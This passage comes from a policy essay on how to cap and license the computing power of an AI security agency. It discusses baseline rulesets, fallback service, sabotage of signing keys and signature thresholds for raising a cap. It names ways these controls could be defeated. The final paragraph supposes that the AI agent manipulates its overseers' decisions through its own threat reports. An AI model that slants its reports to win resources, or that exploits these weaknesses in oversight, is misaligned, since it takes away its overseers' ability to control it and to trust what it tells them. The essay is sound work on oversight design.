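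The last option is a minimum service that nobody can switch off. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest "baseline rulesets", which would always allow a chip to do small-scale or approved work, even without a licence. The rulesets would limit the power of the licensing authority, but overseers could not reliably correct a mistake in them later. Petrie and Aarne add that the minimum is hard to set, because a generous one weakens control and a very small one is almost the same as none.

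If every chip at the 10-megawatt site fell back to 1% of its performance, the site could still run about 2,800 agents at 50 tokens a second each. It could also write a hundred long drafts of a plan for the surprise attack described earlier in about seven seconds. A safer minimum service would run on separate equipment under different operators, with simple software that only blocked known attacks. Governments would have to pay for this system and keep it up to date, although it would do little in most years. It would also be weaker than the main agency, so an enemy could wait to attack until the main agency was cut off.

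A cut-off can also result from a mistake or sabotage. Petrie warns that chips would be permanently useless if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, and that a broken network could stop new licences from reaching the chips. An enemy could therefore disable a country's security agency by attacking the people who sign its licences. Backup keys make it harder to destroy every copy, but each backup could be stolen.

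Chandra and colleagues recommend a pause with a fair review instead of an instant shutdown. Their scheme would not suit an armed agency because it excludes military systems and other uses that could cause irreversible harm.

### Who may change the number

A cap can stand until overseers amend it, or it can expire on a set date, like an annual appropriation. If overseers cannot agree, the institution keeps the same allowance under a standing cap but has nothing once an expiring cap lapses. Expiry also creates a crisis at every deadline, which overseers may avoid by renewing the allowance automatically. Congress often misses its appropriations deadline and passes a temporary extension, usually at about the previous year's funding level.

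Overseers could make an allowance easier to renew than to raise. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for major changes to a guard processor's rules than for adjustments within a set range. For example, three of five signatories might be enough to renew the existing allowance, while an increase would need all five. Petrie and Aarne also note that an update could change who approves future updates. Unless the rule on who approves updates is harder to change than the cap, an institution that won over enough signatories once could permanently remove the safeguard.

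Chandra and colleagues propose a ceiling that no vote can raise. In their scheme, people affected by an AI agent contribute a special currency for or against its operation in each period. Support from many people counts for more than the same sum from a few. If the agent has enough support, it receives

computing released = min(Γ, *s*),

where *s* is the amount that the support justifies and Γ is a limit set by outside safety tests. The testers who certify Γ would then decide how far the number could rise.

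The agent has no vote under the scheme, but it might manipulate the people who do, which Chandra and colleagues consider an open problem. A security agency would be well placed to do this because its overseers would rely on its threat reports to decide how much computing it needed.
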